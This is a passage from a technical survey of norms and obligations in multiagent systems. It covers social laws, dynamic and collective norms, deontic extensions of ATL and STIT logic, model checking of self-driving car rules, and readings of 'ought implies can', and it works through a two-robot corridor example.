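means that if b loses the action "go" wherever a has not passed, no crash can occur. A plus sign in place of the minus sign would grant the action. If a revocation would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there.

In the main example, two robots have to take an oxygen tank from the salon to a patient called Bob, and they must both push it in the same direction. The salon, Bob's room and a balcony form a circle. One robot can move left or right, but the other can only move left, so they have to take two steps left, across the balcony. If the second robot also receives the action "right", they can reach Bob in one step.

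But the balcony is warm, and the tank should stay cool. The formula therefore grants "right" to the second robot, then revokes "left" from the first one everywhere except in Bob's room. The robots then cannot take the tank onto the balcony before they have been to Bob. Revoking "left" without granting "right" would also keep the tank off the balcony, but the tank would be stuck in the salon because the first robot could push only right and the second only left.

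ATL cannot express grants or revocations, and Galimullin and colleagues prove that neither operator can replace the other. Their logic can also express whether a law, as van der Hoek and colleagues define it, is effective, provided that each state has a unique label that conditions can use to identify it.

Model checking is still P-complete, since each update in the formula adds only one more model on which to run the ATL algorithm. Determining whether some sequence of updates, no longer than a given bound, makes a goal true is NP-complete. The length is bounded because a designer may be unable or unwilling to change a system very much.

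### Norms with a memory

All twelve effective laws in the corridor force one of the robots to go first. A list cannot avoid this, because the robots may spend many steps at start and the list forbids the same actions every time. A norm that keeps track of the past can do better. Consider a norm with two states of its own, which alternate at every step:

- *a's turn*: b may not go at start.
- *b's turn*: a may not go at start.

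This norm allows only one robot to enter the corridor at a time, so the two never crash. Each robot can guarantee its passage by waiting for its turn, or by following if the other has already gone through, but the norm doesn't require either to go. The arrangement assumes that both robots can see whose turn it is.

*Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) is an early treatment of such dynamic norms. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) models them as small machines that run alongside the system. At each step, the machine reads the current facts, outputs a set of forbidden actions, and updates its state. The paper's examples include a limit on the number of support requests in a given period and a ban on starting an experiment before it has ethical approval.

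To find a suitable norm automatically, Alechina and colleagues add an extra player, the normative agent, to the model. At each step, this player chooses a set of bans that apply to the other agents at the next step. They prove that a norm achieving the objective exists exactly when the normative agent has a strategy that achieves it. Such a strategy translates directly into a norm, so finding a norm becomes a matter of finding a strategy, which is a standard problem for a model checker.

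The cost depends on the objective, which can be any ATL* formula. Alechina and colleagues distinguish two common kinds:

- A strategic permission requires that a group can achieve something, for example that each ambulance can always park in its own place at a hospital. Synthesis takes at most doubly exponential time.
- A strategic prohibition requires that a group cannot achieve something, for example that a group of young offenders cannot organise a road race. Synthesis takes at most triply exponential time.

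For the ambulances, the program searches for a norm and a strategy that together succeed whatever the other agents do. For the road race, it searches for a norm under which the other agents can respond to every strategy of the young offenders in a way that stops the race. This requires another switch between "there is" and "for every", which adds another exponential to the bound. If the prohibition applies to all agents acting together, no other agents are left to respond, and the bound is doubly exponential again.

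A new norm can undo what earlier ones achieved. A speed limit for everyone stops the road race but also slows the ambulances. Alechina and colleagues suggest adding the old objectives to the new one, which would lead to a limit for the young offenders alone. They also consider repairing a system by removing norms. With k norms in force, the program checks the objective for each of the 2ᵏ sets of norms it could remove.

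### Duties that depend on what others do

Suppose a designer wants exactly one robot to enter the corridor at the first step but does not care which. The rule would allow (go, wait) and (wait, go) and forbid the other two joint actions. Separate lists of forbidden actions for each agent cannot express this rule, because if a and b are each allowed to go or to wait, all four combinations are legal.

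*Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) raises a general objection to the earlier work. If each agent has its own list of forbidden actions, its duties can't depend on what the others are doing at the same moment, as they do under many social norms. The paper offers two ways to express such duties. An individual norm forbids actions to an agent depending on how many of the others choose each action, while a collective norm directly forbids combinations of actions. The two are equally expressive if every agent complies, but they differ if only some do.

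Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak give the example of a jazz trio with Keith on piano, Gary on double bass and Jack on drums. A musician may not play if either of the others stays idle. Keith must play if Gary and Jack are playing, and similar rules apply to the other two. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak present this norm as one that guarantees a concert, but it does not, because by their definitions the musicians also comply if all three stay idle.

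A similar problem arises in the corridor. The robots choose at the same moment, so a cannot work out whether to go from the rule that exactly one of them should. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak acknowledge that agents may be unable to comply with such norms unless they first agree on what each will do. N1 is less flexible, but b can follow it without knowing a's plans. Forbidding combinations also gives up the independence assumption, because whether a may go then depends on what b chooses at the same moment.

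Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak also give an algorithm for checking systems with many agents. It takes time polynomial in the number of agents when the numbers of states and actions are fixed. This holds only for homogeneous systems, in which the next state depends on how many agents choose each action, not on which agents do. The corridor system is not homogeneous, because it matters which robot goes first. In the jazz example, the usual line-up and one in which Gary and Jack have swapped instruments are the same in the model, since one musician plays each instrument either way.

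### Laws with as few bans as possible

An effective law may forbid more than it needs to. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, look for laws that prevent certain outcomes with the fewest bans. They imagine three factories that each have to dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day contains six bans, two per factory. But three bans are enough. The law can ban the first factory from dumping on day one, the second on day two and the third on day three, which leaves each factory two days to choose from.

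Shi and Naumov study the simplest kind of interaction, in which all agents act once and at the same time. A law prevents the bad outcomes exactly when it forbids at least one action in each of them. Finding the shortest such law is therefore the same as the vertex cover problem for hypergraphs, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. Finding the shortest law is thus NP-hard even without states or future steps, but existing approximation algorithms for vertex cover can quickly find laws that are reasonably close to the shortest.

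Shi and Naumov's laws forbid an action to every agent who has it, which they regard as a form of fairness. If "go" is a single action that both robots share, the only law that prevents a crash at start forbids it to both, and then neither gets through. To obtain N1, the designer must treat a's going and b's going as different actions. Shi and Naumov accept this loss of symmetry where nothing else works, and compare it to traffic lights, which stop one direction while the other moves.

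N1 contains a single ban, so it is as short as a law can be if the only goal is to prevent a crash at the first step. It fails if b must also be guaranteed to get through. A law with few bans leaves the agents more actions to choose from, but may leave some of them less able to reach their goals.

### When actions can fail

The methods above assume that a joint action always has the same result. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and gives each agent numerical rewards instead of a goal that it either reaches or misses. Each agent plans as if it were alone, assuming that the others follow some default behaviour such as standing still, rather than considering the worst case as in ATL. This makes planning much easier, but in the corridor, two robots that each expect the other to stand still would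 both go and crash.

A good social law makes it safe for an agent to plan alone. Fernandez and colleagues measure this safety with a number α. A system is α-robust if every agent receives at least the fraction α of the reward it expected when planning alone, provided that all agents obey the law and follow plans that are optimal by their own calculations. With α = 1, every agent receives at least the full reward it expected.

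To compute the largest such α, a program first solves each agent's planning problem separately and records all the optimal actions in each state. Then, for each agent, it finds the lowest reward that agent could get if every agent chose only from its own optimal actions. It divides this by the reward the agent expected, and α is the lowest of these ratios. The program solves only two planning problems per agent, although the second involves all the agents' joint actions.

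Fernandez and colleagues tested this on small grids, two cells wide and of varying length, with two agents and a heavy penalty for collisions. When the agents had to swap opposite corners, robustness was low, because each had many equally good routes and some led to collisions. A law that made them move clockwise and change rows as late as possible raised α to 1, as long as every move succeeded. When moves could fail, no law or layout in these tests gave perfect robustness.

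In a second set of tests, agents could move fast and risk slipping, or move slowly without that risk at twice the cost per step. Fernandez and colleagues compared the costs with and without a law that required slow movement. With a 20 or 40 per cent chance of slipping, the law lowered costs when the agents travelled in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes. When they swapped corners under the clockwise rule, the law lowered costs on short grids and raised them on long ones. Without the clockwise rule, the law only raised costs, since the agents could still choose routes that collided.

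These results depend on the agents being indifferent to one another. An agent trying to cause a collision could choose actions that the calculation doesn't include, whereas an ATL guarantee would hold even against such an agent, provided it obeyed the law. So far, Fernandez and colleagues can only evaluate laws that someone has already written. They plan to automate the design of laws by searching through sets of forbidden actions, but expect to need better ways of narrowing the search than those that work when every action succeeds.

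## Obligations as formulas in a logic of ability

Once N1 has deleted b's option of going at start, no formula can state what the robots ought to do if b goes anyway. Normative Temporal Logic keeps the violating paths, but its obligations cover only what happens if everyone complies from now on, which is why the crash became obligatory once it had happened. An obligation can guide agents after a violation only if it can be true on the same path where somebody disregards it.

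Several logics combine an "ought" of this kind with a logic of ability. They differ mainly in whether the modeller has to supply ideal states, violation markers, numerical values, or a list of allowed actions.

### Ideal states beside the game

In *Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL*, Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2004) add a second relation between states to the concurrent game structure. This relation links each state to the states that count as ideal from it, whether or not any agent can reach them. Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") is true if φ holds in all the ideal states, and Pφ ("φ is permitted") if φ holds in at least one.

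To represent N1, we can let the ideal states be start, a-through and both-through, whichever state the system is in. Then O ¬crash is true everywhere, even at crash, so the formula crash ∧ O ¬crash can describe a violation. Obligation and ability can also appear in one formula:

O ¬crash ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬crash ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash

At start, there ought to be no crash, and b can ensure that there never is one, but a crash may still happen.

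Jamroga and colleagues also propose an operator UP ("unconditionally permitted"). UPφ means that every state where φ holds is acceptable. In the corridor, P b-passed is true because both-through is ideal, but UP b-passed is false because b has also passed in b-through, a state that breaks N1. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) distinguishes four forms of permission and proves that none of them can be defined in terms of the others.

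Checking Oφ adds one line to the ATL algorithm. The program computes the set of states where φ is true, then collects every state whose ideal states are all in that set.

The weakness of this approach is that the ideal states are not tied to any agent. The formula O ¬crash doesn't specify which robot ought to give way. It remains true in the crash state, where no robot can prevent the crash any more, and it doesn't specify what the robots should do instead. Jamroga and colleagues present the logic as a stimulus for discussion rather than a definitive account of how to combine obligation with ability.

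### Violation markers and deadlines

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, does without a second relation. The modeller instead uses an ordinary fact, here called v, to mark states in which the agents are in trouble for breaking the norm, for instance because the police may now fine them. The obligation

O_A(ρ ≤ δ : v)

reads "coalition A must achieve ρ no later than δ, on pain of v". Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before they turn off. The obligation is true when A has no strategy that brings about δ with ρ still unachieved and v false at that moment. In ATL, this is

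¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) U (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬v)).

An existing ATL model checker can therefore check the obligation without any changes.

For N1, we need a fact b-entered, true at crash, b-through and both-through, and the marker v, true at crash and b-through. Then O_b(a-passed ≤ b-entered : v) means that b may not enter before a has passed, and that v is true if it does. The checker looks for states where b has entered, a has not passed and v is false. There are none, so b cannot reach one and the obligation is true. If we remove v from crash and b-through, b can reach such a state by going at start, so the obligation becomes false at start.

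If we delete only the marker at crash, the obligation is still true at start, because b cannot be sure that going will lead to a crash rather than to b-through. So the formula means only that b cannot count on avoiding the marker if it breaks the rule, and one way of breaking the rule may still lead to an unmarked state.

Regimentation is the limiting case in which v is a contradiction. The formula then means that A has no strategy at all for bringing about δ without ρ.

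Broersen argues that a duty to achieve something is close to meaningless without a condition like δ. A smoker with a duty to stop eventually can always stop later, so there is no moment at which the smoker has broken the duty. The same is true of b at a-through if its only duty is to get through eventually, because after a thousand waits it can still go. A model checker can find the infinite path on which b waits forever, so "eventually" is a sensible requirement for a designer to place on a program. But someone watching the robot would never see a violation, and the duty would never give b a reason to go now rather than later.

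There are exceptions: a borrower who burns a library book has clearly broken the duty to return it some day, and a crash in the corridor has a similar effect. Broersen accepts such cases but replies that nobody can destroy the possibility of stopping smoking, and that reading the duty to return a book as merely a duty not to destroy it would be contrived.

The condition δ need not be a date, and it may never come true. For example, a driver does not have to indicate if they never turn off the road. The condition is a real deadline only if the agents cannot put it off forever, for instance because a clock makes it true after exactly n steps.

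Broersen's definition also has the unwelcome side effect that the formula is true for any ρ if A cannot ensure δ. At start, b cannot ensure that it passes, so O_b(crash ≤ b-passed : v) is true there, which means that b must crash before it passes, even if the model has no markers. Broersen therefore defines a "deliberate" version, which also requires that A has a strategy for violating the obligation. This removes b's duty to crash and keeps its duty not to enter first.

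### Chisholm's scenario

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that has become a standard test for logics of obligation. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Yet the first two suggest that he ought to tell the neighbours, and the last two that he ought not to. Simple formalizations either contradict themselves or make one of the sentences redundant. Broersen uses a different marker for each duty:

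| Chisholm's sentence | Broersen's version |
|---|---|
| He ought to go and help. | He must help before it is too late, on pain of v₁. It will be too late after exactly n steps. |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them. | He must tell them before he helps, on pain of v₂. |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. | If it is settled that he will not help in time, he must not tell them until it is too late, on pain of v₃. |
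| He does not go. | It is settled that he will not help in time. |

The first two lines imply that he must tell the neighbours before it is too late, or he incurs v₁ or v₂. The last two imply that he must not tell them, or he incurs v₃. These do not contradict each other, because each obligation is only a claim about which markers he can avoid. Since he will not help, he cannot avoid v₁, so he gains nothing by telling them. He can still avoid v₃ by keeping quiet, so he should do that.

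Other logicians had proposed that the duty to help ends when the man breaks it, and that the duty not to tell begins only then. Broersen wants all the duties to be in force while the man is still deciding. This requires the fourth line, which treats the man's not going as something he can no longer change. Broersen concedes that it would be better to model it as an intention. The fourth line also contradicts the first if a duty to help requires the ability to help. The advice to keep quiet comes from weighing the markers against one another, which the logic does not do.

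### What the best choices guarantee

John Horty derived obligations from values in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). He worked in STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which represents time as a tree. Each complete branch is a history, or one full course of events. An agent's choice rules out some histories and leaves others open. The agent *sees to it that* φ if φ is true in every history that its present choice leaves open. It does so *deliberately* if φ was also not inevitable.

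Each history has a value, the same for all agents. One choice dominates another if it is better, or at least never worse, whatever the other agents do. Under the dominance ought, an agent ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice it has guarantees φ. For agent b, this is written ⊙[b cstit: φ], where "cstit" is the plain, non-deliberative kind of seeing to it.

Suppose that in the corridor only the first step matters and the values are as follows.

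| | b goes | b waits |
|---|---|---|
| a goes | 0 (crash) | 10 (a is through) |
| a waits | 6 (b is through) | 4 (nothing changes) |

If a goes, b does better by waiting (10 against 0). If a waits, b does better by going (6 against 4). Neither choice dominates the other, so b has no obligation to wait.

Now suppose that b's going first is worth 2 instead of 6. Waiting is then better for b whatever a does, so ⊙[b cstit: b waits] is true. Its truth depends on the situation and not on b's choice, so it holds even if b goes, and the logic can therefore express violated obligations.

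Robot a still has no obligation to go. Going is better if b waits (10 against 4) but worse if b goes (0 against 2), and the definition covers both cases even though b ought to wait. As a group, the two robots have an obligation to let a through first, since (go, wait) has the highest value. So a group can have an obligation even when one of its members has no obligation to do its part.

### Checking a self-driving car

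Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, developed the first model-checking algorithm for the dominance ought. They describe the agent as a finite graph with a weight on each transition, and choose a rule for combining the weights along a path, such as a discounted sum. The program works in two steps:

1. For each action available at the initial state, it computes the highest and lowest value of any path that begins with that action. It discards an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
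2. It uses an ordinary model checker to test whether each remaining action guarantees the required condition.

Excluding the time needed to compute the values, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph and exponentially with the length of the condition.

The first step treats everything the other agents might do as chance, so the program can miss obligations. Suppose that going is worth 0 to b if a goes and 5 if a waits, while waiting is worth 2 and 6 in the same two cases. Waiting is better in both, so by Horty's definition b ought to wait. But the ranges 0 to 5 and 2 to 6 overlap, so the program keeps both actions and doesn't find the obligation.

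Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a published controller for merging onto and exiting a highway. If every car uses this controller, there are no collisions. Their model also allows for reckless drivers, who can cause a collision in almost any state. They found that in those states the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, either forever or just at the next step. This follows from the definition, because an agent is obliged to do only what its best actions guarantee, and none of the car's actions can guarantee safety.

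That is hardly what people mean when they say that a car ought not to crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest a weaker duty, under which the car must see to it that it does not deliberately cause a collision. A car can always fulfil this duty, even when a crash is unavoidable.

In another version of the model, a collision required both the car's refusal to yield and another driver's aggression. When yielding had a high weight, the car was obliged to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, this obligation disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively. However, weights that favoured defensive driving removed the car's permission to leave the highway early, which an ambulance might need.

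Obligations can also change as the agent acts. An agent that now ought to see to it that φ is true at the next step may have no such obligation once that step arrives. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the obligation carries over if the agent chooses one of its best actions now. After a worse action, the values of the remaining histories determine what it ought to do next.

### Consequences of an industrial safety standard

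Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalized part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel's subsidiary Mobileye developed for self-driving cars. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. As written, it permits a standstill in which no car gives way, much as the corridor robots may both wait forever. They therefore add a duty for the cars as a group to give one of them right of way.

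A literal formalization of the rule obliges each car either not to proceed or to have been given right of way by everyone else. If a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, only the second option is left, so the car ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which it cannot do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the rule with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". But this has the same logical form, so the sliding car now ought to see to it that it has been granted right of way.

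Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main objection to the Mobileye rules is that, as they interpret them, the rules allow a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. The rules make a car responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself. Yet a driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake as well, and a third car to run into that second car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the rules as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident. By a theorem of STIT logic, deliberately refraining from refraining from something is the same as deliberately doing it.

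The theorem is sound, but the argument depends on the interpretation. Saying that an accident is not a car's concern does not obviously mean that the car may deliberately decline to refrain from causing it. Also, a car deliberately sees to an accident only if its choice guarantees the accident whatever the other drivers do. Braking that only makes a collision more likely does not count, although most of the cases that worry people are like this. The formalization has found a gap in the rules but does not yet provide a rule to fill it.

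### Allowed actions and expected values

Two recent logics take the standard for obligation from different sources. Rong and Ding's (2025) *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* starts from a set of possible histories, each divided into numbered stages. At every stage, the model labels at least one of each agent's available actions as allowed. O_iφ is true if φ holds in every history in which agent i now takes an allowed action. The labelling resembles a social law, except that the forbidden actions remain in the model, so O_iφ can be true while φ is false.

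Because the logic also has operators for time, it can describe how people create duties. Suppose b has offered to sell a a phone. Then

◇[a]X(O_a[a]paid ∧ O_b[b]delivered)

means that a can see to it that, at the next step, a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that", and [a] means "a sees to it that". Lawyers call this kind of ability a power, and Rong and Ding designed the logic partly to analyse it.

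They prove that a program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true in at least one model, but their only bound on the memory required is doubly exponential. A drafter could use such a program to check whether a set of duties is consistent, but not whether a particular controller has those duties. Rong and Ding acknowledge that they do not explain why some actions are allowed and others are not, or how norms persist over time. As with social laws, separate lists for each agent cannot require that exactly one of two robots go.

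*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) introduces Deontic Action Model Logic, in which obligations also depend on what the agent knows. Each possible situation has a desirability value. For each action, the agent averages the values of the situations it would consider possible afterwards, treating them as equally likely. The formula O_i(α | φ) means agent i ought to do α under condition φ. It is true if i can do α, φ holds afterwards, and no other available action has a higher average.

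Cignarale applies this to a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten and blocking the wrong one saves none, so blocking either shaft saves five on average. Blocking neither saves nine for certain. The agent therefore ought to block neither, although blocking one of the shafts would in fact be better.

In a second example, Alice is about to treat a patient. One drug works almost always but has no effect on patients with a certain allergy, and another works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy, so the drugs' average success rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. Cignarale derives that Bethany has a duty to tell Alice, who ought then to give the second drug.

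This duty depends on the condition φ, which requires that Alice end up knowing about the allergy. The values alone do not produce it, because Bethany's average is 20 whether she speaks or stays silent. In either case she counts both drugs as possible and does not predict which one Alice will choose.

The logic also cannot represent the robots' simultaneous choice at start, because its agents act one at a time. If two actions tie for the highest average, both are obligatory, whereas the dominance ought would require only what both guarantee. The axiom for negated conditions mistakenly omits the requirement that the action have the highest average, so it implies that every action an agent can perform is obligatory, including blocking a shaft in the miners' puzzle. Adding the requirement corrects the axiom.

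### Choosing a standard

| Approach | What sets the standard | Can it express a violation? | Can a program check a given model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic ATL | the modeller's ideal states | yes | yes, with one more line in the ATL algorithm |
| Broersen's reduction | the modeller's violation markers | yes | yes, with existing ATL model checkers |
| Dominance ought | the values of histories | yes | yes, treating other agents as chance |
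| Temporal deontic STIT | a list of allowed actions | yes | Rong and Ding give a procedure only for satisfiability |
| Deontic Action Model Logic | desirability and what the agent knows | not directly, since no action counts as the one performed | Cignarale gives no program, but the averages are easy to compute in small models |

Broersen's reduction is the easiest of the five to adopt for a designer who already has an ATL model, and the only one designed around deadlines. The dominance ought suits controllers that already maximise a numerical reward, because it shows which duties the reward implies. Those duties are harder to foresee than duties written down as rules. In the corridor, changing one value from 6 to 2 gave b a duty to wait, and a designer could make such a change for another reason without noticing the new duty.

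## Ought implies can, and how to test it

Read literally, Mobileye's right-of-way rule obliges a car sliding on a wet road to see to it that everyone else gives way. Most people would deny that the car has this duty, because it cannot fulfil it. They are relying on the principle that ought implies can. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Kant, but *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) points to older forms in Aristotle and Roman law. A program could use this principle to remove impossible duties from a list, but only after someone has decided what "can" means.

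### Ten readings of "can"

Van Berkel and Lyon collected ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature and wrote each as a formula of STIT logic. The formula ⊗ᵢφ means that it ought to be the case for agent i that φ. As before, [i] means "agent i sees to it that" and ◇ means "it is still possible at the present moment that". Every reading has the form "if ⊗ᵢφ, then …", and the table gives the part after "then".

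| Ought implies … | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ | i does not also have the opposite duty |
| actual possibility | ◇φ | φ can come about now |
| ability | ◇[i]φ | i has a choice that guarantees φ |
| violability | ◇¬φ | φ can fail to come about |
| refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | i can see to it that it does not see to it that φ |
| opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | φ can still turn out either way |
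| ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | i can guarantee φ, and φ can also fail |
| control | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | i can guarantee φ and can guarantee its failure |
| normatively can | ⊗ᵢ◇φ | it ought to be possible for φ to come about |
| normatively able | ⊗ᵢ◇[i]φ | i ought to have a choice that guarantees φ |

Most philosophers hold that a duty requires ability, because possibility is too weak a condition. Opening the window is logically possible for someone tied to a chair, but not actually possible. An eclipse of the moon is actually possible, but nobody can have a duty to bring one about. Requiring ability still allows empty duties. Every choice guarantees what is going to happen anyway, so an agent could have a duty to make two and two equal four. The dominance ought has this weakness.

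The readings that mention failure exclude such duties. According to van Berkel and Lyon, von Wright and Peter Vranas accept something close to ability with opportunity, and Michael Stocker arguably goes as far as control. Van Berkel and Lyon do not choose between the readings.

The formulas for refrainability and violability are equivalent in van Berkel and Lyon's logic. If φ can fail, then some choice available to i allows φ to fail, and by making this choice i refrains from guaranteeing φ. Van Berkel and Lyon nevertheless present refrainability as stronger, because a gust of wind can shut a window that somebody ought to keep open, whereas refraining is something the agent does.

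Control is a stronger requirement than ability with opportunity. Suppose robot a has a duty to avoid a crash at the next step. At start, a can guarantee this by waiting, and if a goes, there may be a crash. But a cannot guarantee a crash, since b may wait. The duty meets the requirement of ability with opportunity but not that of control, so the control reading would release a from the duty that people most want it to have.

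### Which readings bring others with them

Most of the order follows from the formulas. Control entails ability with opportunity, which entails ability, opportunity and violability. Ability entails actual possibility, because whatever a choice can guarantee can come about. Actual possibility entails logical possibility, because two opposite duties would add up to a duty to bring about a contradiction, which cannot come about. Under what Van Berkel and Lyon call an endorsement principle, anyone who endorses ability, for example, must also endorse actual and logical possibility.

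They build the readings into logics by placing conditions on the ideal situations, where the agent's duties are fulfilled. Logical possibility requires that there always be at least one ideal situation. Actual possibility also requires that the ideal situations can come about now. Ability requires that the agent have at least one choice that leads only to ideal situations.

Violability is harder to build in, because logics of this kind automatically make anything that is true in every situation obligatory, and nobody can violate a tautology. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore redefine duty in the five readings that mention failure, so that something is a duty only if it can fail or, in the case of control, only if the agent can make it fail. This makes violability and half of control true by definition. They concede that the change may look ad hoc.

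Of the two normative readings, "normatively can" excludes nothing. If φ ought to be the case, it is true in every ideal situation, and whatever is true is possible. "Normatively able" is a real restriction, and it does not follow from logical possibility. Van Berkel and Lyon show this with a failed search for a proof. The search begins by supposing that in some situation w an agent ought to have p, but that it is not the case that the agent ought to be able to guarantee p. The rules of the logic then fill in the rest:

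1. There must be a situation v that is ideal from the standpoint of w and in which the agent has no choice that guarantees p.
2. Since v is ideal, p is true there.
3. The choice the agent makes in v does not guarantee p either, so it leaves open another situation z where p is false.

No rule forces p to be true in z, so the supposition never leads to a contradiction. The three situations, with ideal situations added wherever the logic requires one, form a counterexample. The agent's duties are consistent, but even in the ideal situation p comes about partly by luck. If every line of the search had ended in a contradiction, the steps in reverse order would have been a proof.

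Van Berkel and Lyon also list "normatively able" as independent of ability. This is correct for the bare formulas but not in the logic they use for ability. In that logic, every ideal situation can come about now and the agent has the same choices in each, so an agent that can guarantee p can also guarantee it in every ideal situation.

A search like the one above would run forever, because the logic always requires a further ideal situation. In their 2020 conference paper, van Berkel and Lyon ended the search by inspecting the rules. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) had already given a search that always ends, but only for one agent and without obligations. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) added a check for loops, so that the search for the dominance ought and its variants always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

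Given some facts and a list of duties, a program can determine whether an agent has some further duty, whether a choice the agent is considering would comply, and whether the agent can still fulfil all its duties together. The proof or counterexample also explains the answer.

Proof search takes a lot of computation. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that deciding STIT formulas for several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so the time required may be exponential or worse. Proof search is also often more general than a designer needs. A designer who wants to know whether robot b can get through this particular corridor can use a model checker instead.

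### The readings as ATL checks

Let ψ be the future condition that a duty requires of agent i, such as F b-passed, and let Agt be the set of all agents. The readings translate as follows.

| Reading | Check |
|---|---|
| logical possibility | i's duties are consistent (a test of the list of duties, without the game) |
| actual possibility | ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ψ |
| ability | ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ |
| violability and refrainability | ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ |
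| opportunity | ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ψ ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ |
| ability and opportunity | ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ |
| control | ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩¬ψ |
| normatively can | O⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ψ, in Deontic ATL |
| normatively able | O⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ, in Deontic ATL |

Apart from the consistency test, each check takes only one or two runs of the ATL algorithm. ATL allows the negation of F b-passed, which is G ¬b-passed. But if ψ is an "until" condition, the check for control may need ATL*.

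The translation changes the meaning of "can" from what an agent can guarantee by a single present choice (STIT) to what it can guarantee by a strategy that may take many steps (ATL). Under N2, for example, b's only option at start is to wait, and it might then wait forever. Its present choice does not guarantee that it gets through, so b is unable to get through in the STIT sense. It is able to in the ATL sense, because it has the strategy of waiting once and then going.

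The ATL version suits robots, whose duties usually take several steps to fulfil. But ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ψ means only that b has a strategy to ensure ψ. ATL has no counterpart to [b]φ, which is about the choice b actually makes. Because a strategy takes time to carry out, an agent can lose its ability halfway through. A designer who wants the one-choice version can use ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X in place of ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F.

### A duty to get through the corridor

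Here are the results at start for two duties, "b gets through" and "a gets through". N1 forbids b from going at start, and N2 also forbids a from waiting there. The last two columns come from the models with the forbidden actions removed.

| Duty | Check | No norm | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b gets through | possible | yes | yes | yes |
| | b can ensure it | no | no | yes |
| | violable | yes | yes | yes |
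| | b can ensure its failure | yes | yes | yes |
| a gets through | possible | yes | yes | yes |
| | a can ensure it | no | yes | yes |
| | violable | yes | yes | no |
| | a can ensure its failure | yes | yes | no |

Under N1, b may or may not pass, but it cannot ensure that it passes, because a may wait forever. The duty therefore fails the ability reading if it falls on b alone. The coalition {a, b} can ensure b's passage, so the two robots could have the duty together. Under N2, b has both ability and control.

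N1 is enough for a, because it lets a ensure its own passage and leaves it free to stay where it is. If the designer regiments N2, however, a's passage becomes unavoidable and the duty fails violability. So if a duty requires both ability and the possibility of violation, a can have this duty under N1, but not under a regimented N2 or in the original corridor, where there is too little enforcement for a to ensure its passage.

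The last column assumes regimentation. If N2 is only an obligation, a can still wait at start, and a model without that option gives the wrong answer about whether a can violate its duty. To test an agent's duty, the checker should keep the actions that the norm forbids to that agent and delete only those it forbids to others. For a, this gives the N1 model, in which its duty passes every check. That result depends on b obeying the norm. If b might not, the right model is the original corridor, where a cannot ensure its passage.

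Hard enforcement and obligation can therefore be incompatible. Broersen's deliberate obligations have the same consequence, because they require a strategy for violating the norm and regimentation removes all such strategies. Anyone who accepts only the ability reading can keep both, but must then accept duties that nobody could break.

A designer may not mind losing the duty, since a guarantee is better than a duty as long as the mechanism works. If the mechanism might fail, the specification should also state the obligation. Otherwise, if the mechanism fails and agent a can wait again, nothing in the specification requires it to go.

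For most designers, ability with opportunity seems the best default. It removes duties that an agent cannot fulfil or cannot avoid fulfilling, and unlike control, it keeps the duty not to crash.

### Duties of groups and their members

When a coalition has a duty, each member still needs to know what to do. Horty's chapter *Group Oughts* (2001) extended the dominance ought to groups. *The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) uses a simpler version in which every joint action of all the agents is either ideal or not. A group ought to see to whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. "Ought implies can" is then a theorem, because every group has at least one undominated action.

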